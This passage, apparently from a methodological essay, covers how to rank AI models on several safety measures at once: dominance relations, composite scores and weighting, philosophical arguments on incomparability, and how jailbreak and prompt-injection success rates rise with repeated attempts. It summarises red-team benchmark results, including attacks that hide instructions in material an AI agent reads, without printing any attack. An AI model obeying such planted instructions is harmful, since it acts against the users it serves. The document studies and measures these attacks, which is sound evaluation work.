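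The labels can change the result. If we label harm as ordinal, generalized dominance is the same as first-order dominance, and F and S are incomparable. If we instead label it as numerical, score it in whole numbers from 0 to 8, and find every value in the data, equal steps must have equal utility. The method then compares averages, and S dominates F. Labeling harm as numerical therefore assumes that a harm of size 8 is eight times as bad as a harm of size 1, which is what people disagreed about. It is fairly safe to treat accuracy as numerical, but much less safe to treat the severity of harm that way.

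Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, use this relation to define the GSD-front, the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates in the generalized sense. It is never larger than the Pareto front and is often smaller. They illustrate the difference with invented results, two rows of which are:

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
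|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Third | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

The second and third classifiers each beat the other on two data sets, so both are on the Pareto front. But if we ignore which data set produced which result, their results differ only in that the third has a 0.99 where the second has a 0.96. The third therefore dominates the second, so the second is not on the GSD-front.

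Ignoring which data set produced which result makes sense if the data sets are a random sample of the problems the user cares about. If we ignored which safety prompt produced which result, a failure on a question about weapons would count the same as a failure on a question about insults, unless severity was one of the measures.

#### What the test establishes

Since the data sets are only a sample, Jansen and colleagues also provide a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that some rival dominates the classifier, so the user has to rule out dominance by every rival separately to reject it. Rejecting it shows that the classifier is on the front, meaning that no rival is at least as good under all the permitted utility functions. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than any of them. If the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, a rival doesn't necessarily dominate, since there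 may be too little data.

The team used this method to compare seven classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML, an online platform for machine-learning experiments. They treated accuracy as numerical, and training time and running time as ordinal because times depend on the computer. A simple decision tree dominated four of the others in the sample, and the remaining 17 of the 21 pairs were incomparable. This left the decision tree, random forest and k-nearest neighbours on the GSD-front. All seven classifiers were on the Pareto front, so the generalized method narrowed the choice without weights.

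They then tested the support vector machine classifier. They found statistically significant evidence that four of its six rivals did not dominate it, but no such evidence for the other two, the decision tree and logistic regression. The result would have held even if 7 of the 80 data sets had been unrepresentative in the most unfavourable way.

A second experiment compared a newly proposed classifier with five established ones on 62 data sets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB). It measured accuracy and, on two ordinal scales, how well accuracy held up when the data contained errors. The test did not reject the null hypothesis in any of the five comparisons. The new classifier may therefore be worse than an established one on all three measures, although the experiment doesn't prove that it is.

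Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, applied the method to language models. For the openings of 50 Wikipedia and news articles, they compared the human continuation with five generated by the model Qwen 2.5-7B, each using a different decoding strategy (a rule for choosing the next word from the model's probabilities). They used one automatic quality score as a numerical measure and two people's ratings from 1 to 5 as ordinal measures.

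They conclude that human text "maintains superior or equivalent quality". The test alone supports a weaker claim, since a member of the front can also be incomparable with the rest. Two of the paper's authors did the rating, though they did not know which text was which. The method avoids weighting its three measures against each other, but one of them, the automatic score, is a weighted combination of fluency, coherence and diversity.

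### Repeated attempts

Failures can also be distributed differently over repeated tries at the same prompt. Suppose one model fails independently with probability 2% on every try at every prompt, and another always fails on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. The first model fails at least once in k tries with probability 1 − 0.98^k, while the number of tries makes no difference for the second.

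| Tries per prompt | Model that fails at random | Model that fails on fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 5% |

The two curves cross at the third try, so a leaderboard ranks the random model first if it reports one or two tries and the other model first if it reports three or more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that attack success rates often give the share of harmful requests for which at least one try succeeded, so they rise with the number of tries even if the attack has not improved. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries.

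Second-order dominance can favor the worse model when attackers can retry. If the outcome is each prompt's success rate, the random model scores 98% on every prompt, while the other model scores 100% on most prompts and 0% on some. The random model second-order dominates because it has a higher average and no variation. But it is the worse choice against an attacker who can try three times or more, because such an attacker gains far more when a prompt's failure rate rises from 0% to 2% than when it rises from 98% to 100%. Someone worried about persistent attackers therefore isn't risk-averse about failure rates in the sense that second-order dominance requires. For them, the relevant outcome is whether the attacker ever succeeds.

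Real models fall between these two patterns. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Against Opus 4.5, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every try had been independent with the same chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. So the attacks must have succeeded much more easily in some cases than in others, or later tries must have been too similar to earlier ones to add much.

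*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that near-identical tries, independent variations and attacks that adapt to earlier answers produce different curves. It recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the evaluation and reporting results for all of them, because otherwise a tester could report only the number that gives the best-looking result.

Anthropic did report several numbers of tries in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. These are its results on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan:

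| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These curves don't cross, and all three columns give the same ranking. The choice of test affected the ranking more. In a second test, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.3% of tries and against Opus 5 in 2.7%, so Opus 5 was now the more robust of the two. This test was designed to favor the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models.

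In the second test, the size of the difference between the models also depends on whether we count tries or scenarios. Each try was about 3.5 times as likely to succeed against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but the attacker eventually broke 31 scenarios with Fable 5.1 and 27 with Opus 5. An attacker who needs only one success would find the two models almost equally vulnerable.

A low success rate per try can also hide differences between kinds of harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, found that attacks rarely succeeded on any given try in any domain. But a persistent search eventually succeeded in most scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations and other harms, compared with fewer than half of those involving biological and chemical harms.

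Few developers publish enough to draw such curves. In a comparison of four developers in mid-2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how prompt-injection results changed with the number of tries. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3. A single score can leave out large differences between settings and numbers of tries. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% within 200 tries. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 tries succeeded.

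### Average and consistent performance

The same distinction applies to ordinary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model is right on a single try, on at least one of four tries, and on all four. Because the questions come in families of four close variants, the researchers could also estimate how often a model gets all 16 tries in a family right, with four tries per variant.

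| Model | One try | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the invented model that fails on fixed prompts. Its score barely changes with the number of tries, so nearly all its wrong answers must be on the same few questions. GPT-6.2 Sol's mistakes are more scattered. Sol scores higher if one right answer in four is enough, as it might be for a user who can recognise a right answer, while Astra scores higher if all four must be right. But both gaps are within the margins of error, so these results don't establish that the order of the two models changes.

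Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra have the same score on one try. Neon is 2.4 points ahead on whole families, but the margin of error on each of those scores is 5.8 points.

Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, got all 16 tries right in 80.5% of families, and would have done so in 77.4% if its failures on the four variants had been independent. If jailbreaks work similarly, a model that fails only on a fixed set of prompts is less safe than it looks, because an attacker can reword a prompt that doesn't work.

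Requiring consistency changed the order of the 18 models very little, with only two of the 153 pairs switching order between the single-try score and the score on whole families. In aiXamine, by contrast, almost every pair of leading models was incomparable. The likely reason for the difference is that both scores here come from the same answers to the same questions.

The gaps between models changed much more. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on whole families. Part of that gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures because the questions are harmless. Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of tries, but those refusals lowered its score on whole families by 4.4 points. The single-try scores were therefore a good guide to which model was more reliable, but not to how often each one could answer 16 easy questions without a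 mistake.

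## What it can mean that neither model is safer

When neither of two models dominates the other, one may still be safer overall. In the opening example, model A scored 90 on jailbreak resistance, 70 on privacy and 80 on harmless requests answered, while model C scored 70, 80 and 95. There are at least four reasons we might be unable to say which is safer, and they need different remedies.

| Why we can't say which model is safer | What would settle it |
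|---|---|
| We have too little data about the models, or about the harm their failures cause | More testing and better evidence about harm |
| People disagree about how much each measure matters | Agreement on the weights, or a separate ranking for each user |
| The word "safer" is vague | A more precise definition |
| No fact makes either model safer, and they are not equally safe | Nothing, unless one of the models changes substantially |

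More testing could rank GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, which are incomparable only because of two gaps of 0.3 points, but it is unlikely to rank A and C, whose gaps are 10 to 20 points.

When members of a group weight the measures differently, the group can lack an agreed ranking of two models even though each member has one. Suppose we give jailbreak resistance a weight of w and split the rest equally between the other two measures. A's weighted average then exceeds C's by 20w − 12.5(1 − w), so A is ahead when w is above about 38.5%. A company with a public chatbot might choose 50% and rank A first, while a clinic with confidential records might choose 30% and rank C first.

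Vagueness and the absence of a fact are harder to tell apart. In both cases, one person can know all the scores, think carefully about what matters, and still be unable to say which model is safer. Philosophers disagree about which explanation is right.

### Incommensurability and parity

Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) traces the current debate to Joseph Raz. In 1986, Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and he used the small-improvement test to identify such pairs. He took "better", "worse" and "equally good" to be the only ways two things can compare, so he concluded that incommensurable options are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "incommensurable" in a weaker sense, to mean lacking a common unit of measurement, so incommensurable options can still be comparable. For example, model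 A can be better than model B on every measure even if no unit covers both jailbreaks and privacy leaks.

Donald Regan objected that we may not know which option is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies by comparing a cup of coffee with a cup of tea. You can know that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. No hidden fact about your taste could prove you wrong. This reply is less convincing for AI models, because nobody can judge how much harm a model will cause as authoritatively as they can judge their own taste.

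Chang agrees with Raz that some options are neither better, worse nor equally good, but she thinks we can still compare them. She proposes a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her chaining argument for it concerns the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo:

1. Neither is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so Mozart and Talentlessi are comparable.
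3. A series of small changes, each in a single aspect of creativity, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
4. A small change of this kind can't make a comparable pair impossible to compare.
5. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, and a fourth relation must hold between them.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument looks like the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. If "comparable" is vague, step 4 may seem true for the same reason. If it is precise, Elson argues, step 4 is either circular or won't persuade anyone who doubts it. Chang answers that comparability, unlike baldness, doesn't seem to come in degrees, though she admits this may not be decisive.

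Chang also describes a case in which step 4 fails. Suppose one profile counts as better only if it dominates the other. The profiles (10, 9) and (9, 10) are then incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second profile to 10 makes it better than the first. The partial order on model profiles uses the same rule, so the chaining argument doesn't apply to it. The argument could apply to overall safety only if we can weigh a gain in jailbreak resistance against a loss of privacy.

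### Vagueness

In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, John Broome argues that all these cases are cases of vagueness. A vague word has several admissible precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every one of them. Suppose the sharpenings of "safer" give jailbreak resistance any weight from 30% to 50% and split the rest equally. C is safer if the weight is below 38.5% and A is safer if it is above, so it is indeterminate which model is safer.

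Broome originally relied on what he called the collapsing principle. If C is definitely not safer than A, but it is unclear whether A is safer than C, then A has the stronger claim to being safer, and under the principle it definitely is. If there were a range of models that were definitely neither safer than A, less safe than A, nor equally safe, the range would have blurred edges. A model on the upper edge would definitely not be less safe than A, but it would be unclear whether it was safer. The principle rules this out, so there can be no such range.

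Elson argues in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the principle is false or empty, and Broome now accepts one of his counterexamples. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. But China is definitely large, and the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

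Broome still thinks that the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he now relies more on two other arguments. One is that an option's claim to be better than another can be stronger or weaker. Let A+ be a version of A with one more point for privacy. It beats C at every weight above 37.5%, so it is safer than C on slightly more of the admissible meanings than A is. If there were no fact about how C compares with either version, A and A+ would seem to have equally strong claims to be safer than C, even though A+ is better than A.

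Broome's other argument concerns two choices in a row. His example is a student who must choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French Forces, but the argument also applies to a buyer of AI models. On Monday the buyer turns down A+ and takes C, and on Tuesday the buyer replaces C with A. The buyer now has A, although A+ was available and better. If no fact ranks C against A or A+, neither choice was wrong in itself. If "safer" is vague, however, at least one choice was definitely wrong, even if it is indeterminate which. Taking C on Monday was wrong if the weight is above 37.5%, and taking A on Tuesday was wrong if it is below 38.5%, so every possible weight makes at least one of them wrong.

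Chang gives two replies in the same collection. The first is that we can settle a vague question by stipulation. If a man is a borderline case of baldness, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if we arbitrarily declare one of two careers better, the question of which is better remains open. Leaderboards seem to resemble the career case. A tester can define "safer" as an equally weighted average, which puts C above A, but a buyer can still reasonably ask whether privacy deserves a third of the weight. A defender of vagueness could answer that evaluative words are always open to dispute. Chang responds that this would be a new kind of vagueness, which would need its own explanation.

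Chang also denies that two such choices must include a mistake. She thinks people may rationally change direction even when this leaves them worse off, for example by turning down a banking career for one in design and later going into banking without the original bonus. This is plausible for careers, because choosing one is partly deciding what to commit yourself to. It is much less plausible for a company whose choices leave it with a less safe model than it could have had.

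Both explanations could also be right. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, describes a formal model of value that allows for both. The vagueness view can also be defended without the collapsing principle, as Elson does in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

### The case for universal comparability

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject the idea that there could be no fact about how two models compare. They argue that if two things can be assessed for some quality, one of them always has at least as much of it as the other. One of their main arguments comes from ordinary language:

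1. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" seems to imply "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's".
2. The same inference seems valid for every comparative, including ones with made-up words.
3. If neither paper were at least as good as the other, the first sentence would be true and the second false.
4. The best explanation of why the inference seems valid is that this never happens.

If Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl are right, anyone who says that C is not as safe as A must also accept that A is safer. A critic could answer that people usually say "not as good" only when they already assume they can rank the two things, so the inference would seem valid even if it failed in unusual cases. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from their principle and acknowledge that critics may see these as reasons to reject it.

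Their principle would not justify any particular leaderboard. They treat "at least as interested in every subject" as several comparisons combined, which the principle doesn't cover. "At least as safe on every measure" has the same form, so models can still be incomparable in the partial order on profiles. They also accept that comparatives are often vague. It could therefore be true that either A is safer, C is safer or the two models are equally safe, but indeterminate which of the three holds.

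### Choosing without a complete ranking

Buyers have to choose a model even while philosophers disagree. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. He calls a gap in a ranking tentative if more information or thought might fill it, and assertive if we claim that the options can't be ranked. So a gap caused by too little data is tentative, but claiming that no fact settles which model is safer makes it assertive. Delaying a purchase to run more tests can help only if the gap is tentative.

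Sen also distinguishes two standards for a choice. Write x ≽ y if x is at least as good as y, and x ≻ y if x is better. From a set S of available options:

- x is optimal if x ≽ y for every y in S;
- x is maximal if there is no y in S with y ≻ x.

Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal. If a buyer ranks A, B and C only by dominance, the models on the Pareto front, A and C, are maximal, and no model is optimal. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* gives the example of someone who can't rank saving a life against winning either of two cash prizes. Only the smaller prize is ruled out, so saving the life and winning the larger prize are both maximal, but neither is optimal.

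A buyer can therefore reasonably choose A or C without deciding which is safer. Broome makes a similar point about Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between its options. The donkey wrongly thought that one option had to be better before it could choose. But choosing a maximal model doesn't show that it is the safest, so we can't infer a safety ranking from what people buy.

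### Incomplete preferences as unanimity

A single number for each option can't represent a preference with gaps of this kind. *Why Not Subagents?* describes someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so those two would also be equal, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. A+, A and C follow the same pattern, with C in the place of anchovy.

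A set of utility functions can represent such gaps. Robert Aumann began this line of work in 1962, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the full result. It applies to preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The preference must be reflexive and transitive, as every partial order is, and it must satisfy two further conditions:

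- **Independence:** mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare.
- **Continuity:** if one series of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q.

There is then a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

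where E_p[u] is the average of u under lottery p. The result holds for any finite list of outcomes and, more generally, for any compact metric space of them. If the preference is also complete, one utility function is enough, as in ordinary expected utility theory.

An incomplete preference therefore works like a committee that ranks two options only when its members are unanimous. First-order stochastic dominance is an example, where the committee is everyone who prefers less harm to more. The theorem allows several interpretations of the members. They could be people with different priorities, or the admissible meanings of a vague word. They could also be just a mathematical description of one person who thinks no fact settles the comparison.

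If each member ranks models by a weighted average of their scores, which the theorem doesn't require, the committee is a set of admissible weights. If every non-negative weighting is admissible, the committee's ranking is the same as the partial order on profiles. But suppose jailbreak resistance must have a weight between 30% and 50%, with the rest split equally. A and C are still unranked relative to each other, but C now beats B, because B beats C only when that weight is above about 57%. Limiting the weights can rank some incomparable models without ranking all of them.

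### The money-pump argument

Some philosophers think that it is irrational to leave any pair of options unranked. Their main argument is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable but together leave a person worse off. Broome's two choices become a money pump if the buyer starts with A+:

1. The buyer has A+ and prefers it to A, but has no preference between C and either of them.
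2. Someone offers C in exchange for A+, and the buyer may accept because A+ is not better than C.
3. Someone then offers A in exchange for C, and the buyer may accept because C is not better than A.
4. The buyer now has A, which is worse than the A+ they started with.

A complete and transitive ranking would prevent this. If A+ is better than C, the buyer refuses the first trade. If it isn't, C is at least as good as A+ and therefore better than A, so the buyer refuses the second. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses an argument of this type to conclude that rationality requires completeness.

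The usual reply is that the buyer's preferences permit both trades but don't require them. The buyer could make it a rule never to choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. They could still exchange A+ for C, but could not then exchange C for A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

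Under this reply, whether a buyer may accept an offer depends on their past choices. If two buyers both have C and are offered A, only the one who gave up A+ has to refuse. The money-pump argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, and *There are no coherence theorems* calls that assumption "likely false".

A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent following such a rule settles everything at the start, and may then behave as if its preferences were complete. This would not be a serious problem for a buyer, who can commit to C without claiming that C is safer.

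But the simple version of the rule can be too strict. Suppose the buyer gives up A+ for C and then learns that C leaks medical records. If A+ is no longer available, the buyer should be free to switch to A, even though A is worse than the model they gave up.

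## Composite scores: scaling, weights and averages

A composite score ranks any two models unless their scores are equal, even if each does better on some of the measures. To build one, testers flip any measure where lower is better, put all the measures on one scale, choose weights, and combine the results. Each of the last three steps can change which model comes first.

### Direction and scale

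Reversing a measure so that higher is better usually takes only a subtraction. If 4% of jailbreak attempts succeed, jailbreak resistance is 96. One of the fairness tests in aiXamine, the nine-measure evaluation by Deniz and colleagues, uses Cramér's V, which is 0 when a model's predictions have no connection with demographic group and 1 when the connection is as strong as possible, so the team scores it as 1 − V. ConfAIde, the test of agreement with people's judgements about privacy, produces a correlation between −1 and 1, which the team rescales to run from 0 to 1. A model whose judgements are uncorrelated with people's therefore scores 50 out of 100 on ConfAIde, while a model scores 0 on jailbreak resistance if every jailbreak attempt succeeds.

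Even on a single measure, the meaning of a one-point gain depends on the starting score. A model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its failures, while one that goes from 50% to 51% has reduced them by only 2%. An average of percentages counts both gains equally. The usual alternative is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, tested 12 models on harmful requests, first plain and then inside published jailbreak templates. The templates raised the attack success rate by 59.0 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 10.8 for the largest. In log-odds, the two increases were much closer, at 2.9 and 2.1.

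The choice of scale can decide a ranking. GPT-5 leads Claude-4.5 by 1.8 points in aiXamine's overall score. If we convert all nine scores to log-odds and average them with the same equal weights, Claude-4.5 leads instead, mainly because it scores 98.5 on jailbreak resistance and GPT-5 scores 90.2, which means GPT-5 fails about 6.5 times as often. The right scale depends on whether someone cares about the number of failures, which percentages show, or about how many times more often one model fails than another, which log-odds reflect better.

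### Scaling by the best and worst model

Many composite scores use min-max scaling, which the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes as commonly adopted. It replaces a score x with

100 × (x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the pool. The worst model on each measure gets 0 and the best gets 100. This puts measures with different units on one scale, but it also makes every model's score depend on which other models the tester included.

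aiXamine doesn't use min-max scaling, but we can apply it to the team's published scores to see what would happen. The table gives GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3, with equal weights throughout.

| Scale | GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3 |
|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.2 |
| Min-max over the top 20 models | −0.8 |
| Min-max over the top 20 plus R1-Llama3.1-8B | 1.4 |

Min-max scaling moves Gemini 3 into first place, and adding one more model moves GPT-5 back into first. The added model, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, has the lowest overall score of the 42 models in the extended table, so nobody choosing between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 would consider it.

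One model in the pool scores only 2.6 on adversarial robustness, and including it changes the scaled scores. Among the top 20, scores on that measure lie between 61.6 and 77.2, so Gemini 3's lead of 5.6 points over GPT-5 becomes 36 points after min-max scaling. With the score of 2.6 included, the same lead becomes 7.5 points. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings, warns about both effects: outliers distort the scaled scores, and min-max scaling gives more influence to a measure on which scores are close together, because it stretches their range.

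Pal's study contains a more extreme case. It offers a composite safety score for readers who want one number, made from four sub-scores:

- the attack success rate with jailbreak templates;
- the share of replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply;
- the increase in attack success that the templates cause;
- the gap in attack success between requests about cybercrime and requests related to weapons of mass destruction.

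Pal applies min-max scaling to each of the four sub-scores across the 12 models, multiplies the results together and takes the fourth root, so a zero on any sub-score makes the composite zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 0, and Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20. Removing Qwen2.5-0.5B from the pool makes Llama-3.2-1B the worst model on the first three sub-scores, and its composite falls from about 20 to 0 without any change in its answers. Pal presents the composite as descriptive only and notes that the best model on each sub-score gets 100 by construction.

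A tester can avoid this by fixing the endpoints in advance, for instance at 0% and 100% of attacks resisted. Standardisation, which subtracts the pool's mean and divides by its standard deviation, doesn't solve the problem because both also change when a model joins or leaves.

### Weights as exchange rates

The commonest composite is the weighted mean,

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1 and s₁ to sₙ are the model's scores. If a model loses one point on the first measure, it needs w₁/w₂ points on the second to get back to the same total. The weights therefore fix an exchange rate between every pair of measures, and the rate is the same for all models, however high or low their scores. Here is what that means for GPT-5 and Claude-4.5:

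| Measure | GPT-5 minus Claude-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | +10.0 |
| Code security | +9.4 |
| Fairness | +6.1 |
| Harmless requests answered | +5.6 |
| Hallucination | +3.1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | +1.4 |
| Safety alignment | −1.4 |
| Jailbreak resistance | −8.3 |
| Privacy | −9.3 |
| Sum | +16.6 |

Dividing 16.6 by nine gives GPT-5's lead of 1.8 points. With equal weights, its 9.4 extra points on code security more than make up for the 8.3 it loses on jailbreak resistance. Accepting this ranking means treating one more successful jailbreak in a hundred as about as bad as one more insecure program in a hundred.

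Equal weighting gives jailbreak resistance and privacy a combined 22% of the total weight. If we raise that share, keeping the two weights equal and dividing the rest equally among the other seven, Claude-4.5 takes the lead once the share passes 36%. A hospital, or any organisation whose public chatbot can access private records, could reasonably choose such weights.

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produced them. It adds that equal weighting is also a choice and can hide a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters. Equal weights at one level usually mean unequal weights at another. Deniz and colleagues list nine tests under safety alignment and only one under out-of-distribution robustness, but both measures have the same weight. The one test of unusual writing styles therefore counts as much as all nine tests of how models handle plainly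 harmful requests. Averaging all the tests directly would remove this imbalance, but safety alignment would then count nine times as much as out-of-distribution robustness.

### Six sets of priorities and 10,000 random ones

To find out how much the weights matter, Deniz and colleagues re-ranked their top 15 models under six sets of weights, each meant for a different kind of user.

| User | Measures with extra weight | First place | GPT-4o's rank |
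|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | GPT-5 | 7 |
| Healthcare | Hallucination, privacy, safety alignment | Claude-4.5 | 3 |
| Code assistant | Code security, adversarial robustness, jailbreak resistance | GPT-5 | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, harmless requests, out-of-distribution robustness | Gemini 3 | 5 |
| Content moderator | Safety alignment, jailbreak resistance, harmless requests | GPT-5 | 12 |
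| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o | 1 |

Four different models come first, depending on the weights. GPT-4o ranges from first for research to 14th for code. On average, 27% of the pairs of models switch order between two sets of weights. Deniz and colleagues also report this as a Kendall's tau of 0.455. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Without ties, it equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that switch.

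Some rankings are more stable, with GPT-5 never falling below third and Grok 4 moving only between tenth and twelfth. The rankings also depend heavily on how strongly each profile favours its chosen measures, but the paper describes the profiles only in words and does not give the numerical weights. The team calls them one reasonable choice, based on regulatory and operational guidelines.

They therefore ran a second check that doesn't depend on their choice of users. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, with every possible set equally likely, and ranked all the models under each. The average tau between these rankings and the default one was 0.775, which means that only about 11% of model pairs switched order on average. One of the default top four (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5) ranked first in 82% of the draws.

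This stability is real, because the random weights are often far from equal. With nine measures, the largest weight averages 31%. But the 11% and 27% are not directly comparable, because the first covers every model evaluated and the second only the top 15. Most weightings rank a strong model above a very weak one, which raises tau but doesn't help anyone choose among the leaders. On average, only two-thirds of the default top five stayed in the top five under random weights. The 82% is a share of possible weightings. Few users would consider every set of weights equally reasonable, so it isn't the probability that one of the four is the safest model.

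Only eight models came first in any of the 10,000 draws, although 19 of the top 20 are on the Pareto front. Some of the others may come first only under weights so unusual that the draws missed them, and some may not come first under any weights. Suppose one model scores 90 on the first measure and 50 on the second, another scores 50 and 90, and a third scores 65 on both. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but at least one of them has a weighted mean of 70 or more under any weights, so the third can never come first. A weighted mean can therefore exclude a balanced model that some buyers would reasonably prefer.

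### Four ways to combine the scores

Other formulas are kinder to balanced models. The geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. The minimum keeps only the worst score. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, use a third alternative to combine a safety score x and a capability score y, both between 0 and 1:

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2).

The square root measures how far the model is from (1, 1), where both scores are perfect. Li and colleagues chose the formula because an ordinary average rewards a developer as much for raising one score and neglecting the other as for improving both.

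The formula also works for two safety measures. The table shows four invented models' scores for jailbreak resistance and harmless requests answered. No model dominates another. The highest result in each of the last four columns is in bold.

| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Harmless requests | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Libra's formula | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 99 | 62 | **80.5** | 78.3 | 73.1 | 62 |
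| L | 95 | 65 | 80.0 | **78.6** | 75.0 | 65 |
| M | 88 | 69 | 78.5 | 77.9 | **76.5** | 69 |
| N | 75 | 75 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | **75** |

Each formula puts a different model first because they differ in how far a strong score can compensate for a weak one. Suppose M starts to refuse more harmless requests, and its score for handling them falls from 69 to 68. To regain its old total, M needs one more point of jailbreak resistance under the arithmetic mean, 1.3 points under the geometric mean and three points under Libra's formula. Under the minimum, no gain in jailbreak resistance would help.

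Under Libra's formula, a gain on one score can also fail to make up for a loss on another before that point. If L's score for harmless requests fell from 65 to 64, even perfect jailbreak resistance would not restore its total. The geometric mean penalizes low scores less than Libra's formula does for models like these, whose scores are fairly high, but much more when a score is close to zero. A model with scores of 100 and 0 gets 0 from the geometric mean and 29 from Libra's formula.

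None of the four formulas ranks a dominated model above the model that dominates it, but the minimum can give the two the same score. K, for example, would tie with a model that scored 62 on both measures, although K resists far more jailbreaks.

The formula also affects what developers work on. The OECD handbook says that countries with low scores prefer the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives them more reason to improve their weakest areas. The same should be true of a developer whose model refuses too much. Under the arithmetic mean, the developer can climb the table by improving whichever score is easiest to raise. If a high score on one measure should never make up for a low score on another, the handbook calls both means unsuitable and recommends methods closer to voting, which use only the order of the scores on each measure.

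### Why equal weights don't mean equal influence

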